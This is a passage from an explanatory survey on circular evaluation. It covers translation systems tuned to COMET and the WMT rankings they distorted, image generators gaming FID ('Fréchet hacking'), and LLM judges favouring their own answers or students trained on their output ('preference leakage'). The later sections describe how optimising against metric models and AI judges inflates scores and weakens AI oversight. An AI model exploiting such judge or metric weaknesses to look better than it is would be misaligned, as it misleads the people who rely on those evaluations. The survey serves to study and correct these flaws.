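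Language-model judges behaved more like COMET in MBR. The researchers tested two judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese-to-English translation. Choosing translations by their Prometheus score raised that score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET by 0.8 points. Choosing by InstructScore raised InstructScore from −6.07 to −4.86 but lowered COMET by 0.6 points. These falls are more worrying than a fall in chrF, because COMET gives credit for paraphrases and wasn't used to choose the translations. Each judge's selections also slightly raised the other judge's score, so a developer who tuned with one and checked with the other would have seen an improvement on both.

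### Why a different metric is only a partial cure

The standard advice is to tune with one metric and evaluate with another. This works if the two metrics' errors are unrelated, but most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data. Choosing by BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than choosing by COMET did, which is evidence that the two metrics' errors are related. Their scores also have a correlation of 0.75 on the English to Chinese test set, but this is weak evidence because two accurate metrics should agree.

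In the 2024 contest, Unbabel entered a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language directions, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues checked how well each metric ordered the pairs of systems that included Tower. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric's confidence that one system is better matches the confidence that human ratings support, and has a maximum of 1. COMET scored 0.828, MetricX 0.822 and xCOMET 0.820. Switching to either of the other learned metrics would have gained nothing, and chrF, which scored 0.596, would have been much worse.

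Their own remedy, MINTADJUST, estimates what COMET would have said about a translation if COMET hadn't helped to choose it:

1. Take translations from a system that used no metric, such as Tower-v2 with greedy decoding, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model (here a random forest, which averages many decision trees) to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
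3. Score the affected system's translations with the other metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

If COMET rates a translation far higher than the other scores would normally predict, the method removes the excess. It needs no human ratings, but its users have to know which metric the developers used for tuning.

MINTADJUST improved only slightly on COMET. It matched COMET's score of 0.828 across all pairs of systems, and scored 0.685 against COMET's 0.678 on pairs in which both systems were strong. A variant that used only metrics with references and learned from all the other available systems reached 0.866, but the team identified it only after comparing many variants on the same human ratings. Because the other metrics are also partly distorted, the method can reduce interference but not remove it. The test also covered only one affected system.

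### The 2025 contest

The organisers of the 2025 contest published an automatic ranking before the human results were ready. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they warned that the ranking might favour systems that use MBR or similar reranking. For most languages, it averaged five scores, from MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The organisers hoped that averaging would reduce the bias, but noted that learned metrics are highly correlated and that some teams had used GEMBA, the method behind the language-model judges' scores, as a reward in training.

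*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) then reported the human ranking. For most language directions, annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, had ranked first under automatic scoring in 15 of the 16 directions that people rated. Under human scoring, it tied for first in Italian and Korean but never won outright. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in the human ranking.

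These are some of the larger changes in rank. A range means the systems within it were too close to separate. The human ranks count the reference translation as a competitor.

| System | From English to | Automatic rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
| In2x | Japanese | 2 | 9–16 |
| Mistral Medium | Japanese | 10 | 2–5 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Estonian | 1 | 5–6 |
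| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Egyptian Arabic | 10 | 2 |
| Algharb | Chinese | 4 | 1 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training explains the discrepancy. Its developers computed its reward with a larger version of xCOMET and with GEMBA, using DeepSeek V3 as the judge. The organisers scored it with different but closely related metrics.

In Egyptian Arabic, human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points and GPT-4.1 77.0, but tuning to the metric probably isn't the main reason. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and metrics that don't account for the target language can miss this. Japanese is a better example of the effect of tuning. Human raters moderately favored Gemini over Shy-hunyuan-MT, by 85.8 points to 79.9, while the automatic scores favored Shy-hunyuan-MT.

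A system that uses a metric can still do well. Algharb, which used MBR, rose from fourth to first for Chinese. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best system with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters in 10 translation directions. Its reward may well have improved its translations while raising its scores by more than the improvement justified. Nobody entered a version trained without the reward, so the two effects can't be separated from the contest results.

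The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would rate. They selected the top eight small open systems in each direction and then filled the remaining places, usually up to 18, from the top of the list. For the systems not selected, the automatic rank became the official result. A good system that scored badly on the learned metrics would have missed the human evaluation that could have corrected its rank, much as a relevant document that never enters TREC's pool is never judged.

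### The 2026 contest

For the next contest, WMT (2026) planned to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to have people rate every submission except obviously broken ones. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings in the November conference programme with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces results from the contest's metrics task on how well metrics agree with people across eight language directions. In soft pairwise accuracy on whole systems, a Gemini 3.6 Flash judge scored 0.924, chrF 0.890, COMET 0.862, xCOMET 0.822 and CometKiwi 0.724. The simple character-overlap metric, chrF, scored higher than the learned metrics that developers most often tune against.

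Years of tuning against COMET and related metrics could explain this, but so could the reference translations. According to WMT (2026), the references for this task were machine translations that people had edited, or that the organisers had selected and reviewed automatically, and these may suit chrF better than references written from scratch. COMET and chrF did almost equally well on individual translations. The figures also aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, which covered only pairs that included Tower.

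Tencent's own evaluation relies on a language-model judge, TransRubric, which the team wanted to use both to measure progress and to guide development. TransRubric averages the scores given by two models, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the general translation tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first on TransRubric when allowed to reason before answering, about two points ahead of the next system. It came fourth on GEMBA with an OpenAI model as the judge, but the top four were within 0.6 points of each other, so this is only weak evidence that DeepSeek's model benefited from judging itself. Tencent ranked the systems in these tests using only the two judges, without human ratings that could show which order is right.

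## Image generators and the network that scores them

An image generator usually has no single right answer to match, so researchers take a large set of its images, typically 50,000, and measure how closely the whole set resembles real photographs. The standard measure for nearly a decade has been the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. FID uses a neural network to describe the images, so the evaluation becomes circular when the same network, or a related one, has also helped to train the generator.

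### How FID works

The network is Inception-v3, a classifier trained to sort the photographs in a dataset called ImageNet into 1,000 classes. Just before it chooses a class, it summarises the image as 2,048 numbers, called features. To compute FID, researchers collect these features for the real and the generated images. For each set they calculate the mean μ of the features and their covariance Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. They then treat each set as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and measure the distance between the two clouds:

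FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average generated image differs from the average real one. The second grows when the generated images vary too little, too much or in the wrong ways.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real images. A generator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.25, because its images vary too little on this feature. If its mean is also off by 1, it scores 1.25.

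FID's reliability depends on the features it uses to compare images. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out that one simple calculation turns these features into class scores, so they correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. The researchers mapped which parts of a generated portrait affected FID most and found that they were typically outside the face, around objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

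### Lowering FID without better images

If FID mostly reflects ImageNet classes, matching the classes in the real images should lower it, even if nothing else changes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2, a generator they had trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. They changed only which of the generator's images they selected for scoring.

In the first experiment, they selected images so that Inception-v3's top predictions had the same distribution as for the real photographs, with the same number of "seat belts" and so on. In the second, they generated 250,000 candidates and optimised the probability of picking each one so as to minimise FID. They then measured the Fréchet distance again with features from other networks:

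| Network that supplied the features | Matching the top class | Optimising the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ordinary FID) | 5.30 to 4.70 (−11.3%) | 5.30 to 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV, trained without class labels | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | −0.7% | −4.3% |

The selected images looked much the same as before, although the score had improved by 66%, which would normally count as a breakthrough. Distances measured with ResNet-50 showed a large part of this false gain because ResNet-50 had learned the same classes as the scoring network, whereas distances measured with CLIP showed very little of it. CLIP is unlikely to be simply insensitive, since its distance fell by about 40% in another comparison where the images had visibly improved.

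### Generators that learn from ImageNet features

Nobody would publish a generator that worked by picking images to suit Inception-v3. A generator can pick up the same advantage by accident, though, if its training involves ImageNet features. Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, built such a system. A GAN (generative adversarial network) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Their discriminator used features from EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier, which gives the evaluation a shared source:

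```
ImageNet  →  EfficientNet  →  discriminator  →  Projected GAN
ImageNet  →  Inception-v3  →  FID            →  Projected GAN
```

Sauer and colleagues saw part of the problem and avoided using Inception itself in the discriminator, so that it wouldn't correlate too strongly with FID. They also checked their results with other metrics, which gave the same rankings. But several common alternatives to FID also use ImageNet classifiers, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note, so agreement among these metrics only weakly confirms the results.

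On faces, Projected GAN reached an FID of 3.39, compared with 7.32 for StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for limited data. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report that Sauer and colleagues' own human study found that Projected GAN tended to produce worse and less varied faces than StyleGAN2. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected GAN with a StyleGAN2 model that had roughly the same FID, Projected GAN's faces were more distorted and its CLIP distance was significantly worse.

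The leak of ImageNet classes probably doesn't explain all of Projected GAN's low FID. On photographs of churches, Sauer and colleagues got an FID of 4.40 with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in the discriminator and 3.80 with a version trained by CLIP's method, so features learned without ImageNet labels can lower FID too. Pretrained discriminators can also produce real improvements. In *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021), adding pretrained discriminators lowered FID, and people preferred the new images to StyleGAN2-ADA's 63.5% of the time for cats, 60.5% for churches and 53.8% for faces. Once ImageNet features are part of the training, FID alone isn't enough to distinguish real improvements from the effect of the leak.

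FID can also diverge from image quality when there is no loop. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied why giving the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 more computing steps per image raised its score on ImageReward, a learned measure of quality, but worsened its FID. Two-thirds of the increase in FID came from a single direction in the 2,048-dimensional feature space, which they identified as simplicity of composition. The extra steps produced better pictures, but their scenes were simpler than those in the real photographs. The penalty for this mismatch was arguably correct, but FID doesn't measure how good each picture looks.

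### Training directly on FID

Until recently, developers could tune their generators against FID only indirectly, for instance by keeping whichever version scored best. In principle they could train on it directly, because the formula is differentiable, meaning a training algorithm can calculate how to change the generator to lower its FID. But a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, and a training step handles perhaps a thousand.

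Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, avoided this problem by keeping running averages of the generated images' feature statistics. At each step, the algorithm updates the averages with the new batch, uses them to compute the distance, and adjusts the generator only through the new batch. They apply this method, FD-loss, to generators that have already had ordinary training. With Inception features, it cut the FID of a small generator, pMF-B, from 3.31 to 0.81. The largest version, pMF-H, reached 0.72.

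For comparison, 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which generators don't train on, have an FID of 1.68. FID measures distance from the training set, so a score below 1.68 means that the generated images match the training set's statistics more closely than the validation photographs do, not that they look more real. When Yang and colleagues asked people to compare real photographs with generated images, the photographs beat even the images from the best generator in the study, a version of pMF-H with an FID of 0.77.

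They also showed that a model can score well and still produce poor images. They trained pMF-B with a learning rate 100 times the usual one, and it reached an FID of 2.09 and an extremely high Inception score (an older metric based on the same network), but its images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts.

### Six networks instead of one

To reduce the dependence on Inception, Yang and colleagues proposed FDr6, which averages over six networks. Raw distances from different networks aren't comparable, so they first divide each one by the distance for real validation images:

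FDr = FD(generated, training set) / FD(validation set, training set)

FDr6 is the mean of this ratio across Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. These networks differ in design and training. MAE, for example, learned by filling in hidden parts of images, while SigLIP2 and CLIP learned from captions. Real validation images score exactly 1.

The new measure exposed a gap that FID had hidden, since the strongest earlier generators scored above 3. It also allowed a direct test of how much training on one network helps on another. These are the ratios for pMF-B after training with different features:

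| Features used in FD-loss | Inception | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

None of these generators was trained with CLIP, so the CLIP column is the fairest test. Training on Inception features cut the Inception ratio by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Training on three networks cut the CLIP ratio by 58%. Using more networks therefore produced gains that carried over better to CLIP, although the gains were still larger on the networks used in training.

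The researchers adopted the three-network version as their default, which makes FDr6 partly circular because half of the networks in the score are also in the training loss. This is similar to the metric interference seen in translation. The table below shows the effect by separating the two halves. The first column averages Yang and colleagues' ratios for the three training networks. The second is FDr3, the average for ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP, which *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports as a held-out score.

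| Generator | Three training networks | Three held-out networks (FDr3) | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H, original | 7.65 | 6.09 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H with FD-loss | 1.09 | 2.69 | 1.89 |
| JiT-H, original | 6.25 | 9.07 | 7.66 |
| JiT-H with FD-loss | 0.85 | 4.44 | 2.65 |
| RAE-XL, no FD-loss | 2.59 | 3.92 | 3.26 |

Much of the improvement is real, because FD-loss at least halved the held-out ratios and people preferred the retrained generators to the originals. But JiT-H appears to beat real photographs on the networks used in training, while on the held-out networks it is more than four times as far from the training set as the photographs are. The ranking also depends on the score, since JiT-H with FD-loss beats RAE-XL on FDr6 but loses to it on FDr3.

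That reversal doesn't settle which generator is better, because whether a network counts as held out depends on the generator being scored. Yang and colleagues list RAE-XL among the generators that learned from a pretrained vision network, so the three held-out networks may not be independent of it either.

### Fréchet hacking

Gao and colleagues call it "Fréchet hacking" when training keeps lowering the target distance while the images, or the distances measured with other networks, stop improving or get worse. In one demonstration, they left pMF-B unchanged and searched for a single pattern of noise that would lower FID when added to its images. The pattern was plainly visible and made the images worse, yet it reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

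The problem also appeared in ordinary training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of a run on Inception features, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%, so evaluators who looked only at FID would have recommended longer training.

Their remedy adds a network that keeps learning. The generator is trained to reduce the Fréchet distance in this network's features, and the network then adjusts its features to make the remaining differences larger, much like the discriminator in a GAN. A weakness that the generator exploits in one round can therefore be corrected in the next. This lowered FDr3 from 4.44 to 2.93 for JiT-H and from 2.69 to 2.50 for pMF-H, which had less room to improve.

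FDr3 may slightly overstate the system's performance. Gao and colleagues compared several starting networks and several weights for the new loss, and their main results use the settings with the best FDr3. If they chose those settings for that reason, the held-out networks did have a small influence on the system.

### Whether more networks break the loop

Averaging over more networks makes the score harder to exploit, but developers can train on an average as easily as on a single distance. Yang and colleagues say that FDr6 shouldn't replace human evaluation, that six networks are unlikely to capture everything people notice, and that finding better ones is an open-ended problem. They ran their human study partly to check whether they had "merely found a broader but still hackable automatic metric".

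Gao and colleagues argue that adding more fixed networks to the training loss isn't enough either, because the generator can adapt to whatever all the networks miss. In their experiment, adding a fixed network made every score worse, but it was a second copy of Inception, so the result is weak evidence about adding a different one.

FDr6 has meanwhile become a target for optimization. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best score for pMF-H from 1.89 to 1.45 with a method that also trains on three of the six networks. The paper reports results on the other three separately. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) divides the networks between training and evaluation in the same way.

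This precaution works within one paper but is harder to maintain across a field. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains with ConvNeXt, MAE and DINOv2 features, then reports FDr6 and a five-network version that still includes MAE and DINOv2. Together, FD-loss and this method use every network in FDr6 except CLIP. Even CLIP is closely related to SigLIP2, which improved the CLIP ratio more than any other single network did in the experiments with pMF-B. CLIP and SigLIP2 may miss the same flaws, or SigLIP2's features may simply be better.

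Using held-out networks therefore only delays the circularity, whereas human judgments can break it. In Yang and colleagues' study, 17 participants and 2,929 votes were enough to show that people still preferred real photographs to generated images with less than half the photographs' FID. But the participants judged only how realistic the images looked, so their votes are weak evidence about whether a generator covers the full variety of real photographs, which FID's covariance term was meant to capture.

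## Judges that grade models trained on their own output

Unlike the networks used to compute FID, which only process images, a language model that grades answers can also write them. Developers use the same few strong models for both jobs. For example, they may train a small model on GPT-4o's answers and then have GPT-4o grade it. The small model may score well partly because it has learned to answer like GPT-4o. This concern grew out of a simpler one, that judges favour their own answers.

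### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles. Each model compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote what. The models tended to prefer their own. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, a GPT-3.5 judge with the same standards should prefer its own 40% of the time. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, which is evidence of self-preference that doesn't depend on human ratings.

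The researchers suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those by people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own summaries, their preference for those summaries rose and fell with recognition. On one of the two news collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own, even when the label was false. The other collection showed no clear effect. The judgments also depended on the order of the summaries. GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the two summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

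The main difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a judge may choose its own answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to get around this by comparing only answers of equal quality:

1. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a standard collection of user requests.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, graded them all from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average grades were within 0.25 of each other.
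3. Each of the twenty models judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.
4. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same model chose a given answer both times when other models had written both.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias too close to zero to classify. Even among the thirteen models that could reliably pick out a clearly better answer, only three had a bias smaller than 8 percentage points in either direction.

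The baseline does not remove a judge's general biases, such as a bias towards long answers, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. It counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge's biases. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself.

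The definition of equal quality also depends on two model judges, GPT-5 and Gemini, whose grades had a correlation of only 0.66. Three experts checked a set of deliberately difficult cases and agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but if both judges undervalue something that LongCat does well, some of LongCat's apparent bias is accurate grading.

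### Separating bias from quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings and a regression instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the same nine models then acted as judges. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, the regression is

judge's score = a + b × (human score) + γ × (own answer) + λ × (same family)

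"Own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "same family" is 1 if another model in the judge's family wrote it. Each is otherwise 0. The constant *a* accounts for how lenient or strict the judge is, and *b* accounts for how closely it follows human opinion. With those accounted for, γ measures self-preference and λ measures family bias.

Suppose *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. People rate the judge's own answers 0.7 on average and an unrelated model's 0.5. The judge will then give its own answers an average of 0.81 and the other model's 0.40. Of the 0.41 gap, 0.16 reflects better answers and 0.25 is bias. Without the human ratings, an evaluator couldn't tell how much of the gap was bias.

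Spiliopoulou and colleagues found positive self-preference in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two older Claude models, and negative self-preference in Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but the differences between good models were also small. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and the self-preference was about as large as that gap.

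The method depends on accurate human scores. If the annotators miss part of what makes a strong model's answers better, the regression will count that part as bias. This is a real possibility because, although all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, their agreement was low after allowing for chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). As a check, the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from other models. To avoid circularity, they removed one model family at a time from the data and used only that family's judgments as the reference. The results were similar, but the reference models' scores may contain the same mistakes as the judges' scores.

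Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. Studies often measure self-preference on questions the judge got wrong, because choosing its own answer is then clearly a mistake. But a model that can't solve a problem will probably also struggle to grade it, and may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. So the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own.

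This control removed most of the effect. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 35.3% to 6.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 33.5% to −7.6%. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. The control may remove too much, however, because models often make the same mistakes, and the replacement may contain the same error that led the judge to favor its own answer. A preference for that error still distorts the evaluation, even though it isn't strictly self-preference.

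Recent results are still mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight models' answers to medical questions, and every judge placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on image-and-text tasks. *PADMÉ* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents at work. One of three models judged its own records more accurately than those of other models, one showed almost no difference, and one was 15.7 points less accurate on its own.

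The studies disagree partly because they use different references. The medical study compares each judge with the other judges, so its measure includes any unusual preference that a model applies both when writing and when judging. This broader measure is more useful for studying judges that grade models trained on their output, because a model can pass its preferences on to other models through training data.

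### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied evaluations with three participants. A generator writes the training data, a student learns from it, and a judge grades the student. Preference leakage occurs when the student's score is inflated because the generator and the judge are related. In the simplest case they are the same model:

```
GPT-4o  →  training data  →  student
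GPT-4o  →  grades         →  student
```

A judge and the model it grades can be related by inheritance, when developers build one from the other or train it on the other's output. They can also belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT. The graded model never sees the test questions, so an ordinary contamination check will find nothing.

To measure the leakage, the researchers train two copies of a student, one on answers from model *i* and the other on answers from model *j*. Both models then judge a contest between the students. Let WR(i, j) be the percentage of comparisons that student *i* wins when model *j* is the judge. The preference leakage score (PLS) is

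PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i) ]

AVG(i, j) = ½ × [ WR(i,i) + WR(i,j) ]

AVG(i, j) is student *i*'s average win rate across the two judges. The score is therefore the average boost that students get from their own teachers, relative to each student's average win rate.

Suppose judge A picks student A as the winner 70% of the time, and judge B picks it 50% of the time. Student A's average is 60%, so the boost from its teacher, judge A, is 10/60, or 16.7%. If there are no ties, student B wins 50% of the time with judge B and 30% with judge A. Its average is 40%, so the boost from its teacher, judge B, is 10/40, or 25%. The score is the mean of the two boosts, about 20.8%. If both judges had picked student A 60% of the time, the score would have been zero, even though student A is better.

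When the students are roughly equal, the score is close to the percentage-point gap between the two judges, which is 20 here. The score therefore measures how much the judges disagree, much like the sums above 100% in the summarisation study, but doesn't show which judge is biased.

### What the experiment found

The generators were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues trained copies of two students, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions of the students that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, in case that training had already included another model's output. The students then competed on AlpacaEval 2.0, with 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, with 500 harder ones, which its makers validated by comparing its rankings with human votes. A later experiment added Claude 3.5 Sonnet.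 These are the average scores across the two benchmarks:

| Generators, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

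Leakage on this scale can change which model wins. On AlpacaEval, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's output had a 55.1% win rate against a model trained on Gemini's output when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had almost no leakage as a pair. This makes the other results more convincing, because it shows that the method doesn't automatically produce a positive score whenever two models teach and judge. It also shows that leakage depends on the particular models. The exact values are uncertain, because rewording the judges' instructions raised this pair's Arena-Hard score from −1.5% to 4.5% and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair's from 28.7% to 38.7%.

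But a score of zero doesn't prove that both judges are fair. If GPT-4o and Llama reward the same features of an answer, they may overrate the same student by the same amount, which would leave the score at zero. In that case, a developer who trained a model on GPT-4o's answers and then switched to Llama as the judge would get the same inflated result and take it as confirmation of the first.

There is some evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o shows leakage when paired with Claude, but Llama doesn't, so the two judges' preferences aren't identical. Li and colleagues also had three annotators compare student models' answers to 100 questions. Relative to the annotators' verdicts, Llama's showed the least bias and Gemini's the most.

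### How preferences reach the student

Judges don't seem able to identify answers written by their students. When asked whether one of their students had written an answer, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama did about as well as guessing, or worse. But a small classifier trained for this identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students' answers carry traces of their teachers, which may affect a judge's verdict even if the judge can't identify the source.

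Many of the traces are stylistic. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting had almost the same effect. For Llama and Gemini, the reductions were smaller, from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Rewriting everything with a single model also makes the answers more alike, so the drop may not be entirely due to removing the targeted features.

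Training a student to imitate the generator's answers also seems to cause much more leakage than training it on the generator's preferences. Leakage averaged 23.6% for Mistral students trained by imitation and 5.2% for those trained on the generator's choices between two existing answers. Showing the student a few of the generator's answers in the prompt, without any training, produced no leakage.

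An extra generation of training between the judge and the student did little to reduce leakage. In the inheritance test, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student, and leakage was still 19% to 22%. Judging with a different model from the generator's family reduced it more. Leakage fell to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it was 2.8% with older models from the same two families.

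Developers usually combine data from several sources, so the researchers also replaced part of the generator's data with answers written by humans or by various other models. Leakage fell as the generator's share fell, but there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared, so developers can't assume that a small amount of a judge's output in the training data is harmless.

The effect on public leaderboards is less certain. Vicuna is a family of open models trained on GPT output. Its three versions ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Li and colleagues consider this a substantial impact, but such a small average difference across three related models could easily be due to chance or to the different questions on the two leaderboards.

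### Attempts to remove the leakage

The researchers tested remedies on answer pairs that people had already compared, using GPT-4 as the judge. At least one answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4. The researchers measured "error bias", which is how much more often the judge wrongly favours the related model than wrongly favours its opponent, so the ideal value is zero.

| Remedy | Error bias |
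|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text first | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall correction | 20.7 |
| Corrections that depend on the context | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made much difference. It estimates the judge's bias from similar examples set aside by the researchers, then adjusts each verdict to correct for it. To use it, an evaluator has to know which models are related to the judge, but developers often don't disclose where their training data came from. It is surprising that paraphrasing failed, given how much leakage fell when the researchers removed distinctive style, but the two experiments used different judges and data.

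Yang and colleagues reduced ordinary self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. They had each judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. The method hasn't been shown to work on leakage, where the judge favours a student model rather than itself.

### Judges from other companies

Using a judge from a different company avoids the most direct link between the judge and the model it grades but, as with the rerankers, doesn't remove any errors that the two models share.

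*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two, so an evaluator who relied on company names would have treated them as independent.

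Kim and colleagues then used strong models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did. This effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also understated the accuracy of better models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

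Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity affects grades directly. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

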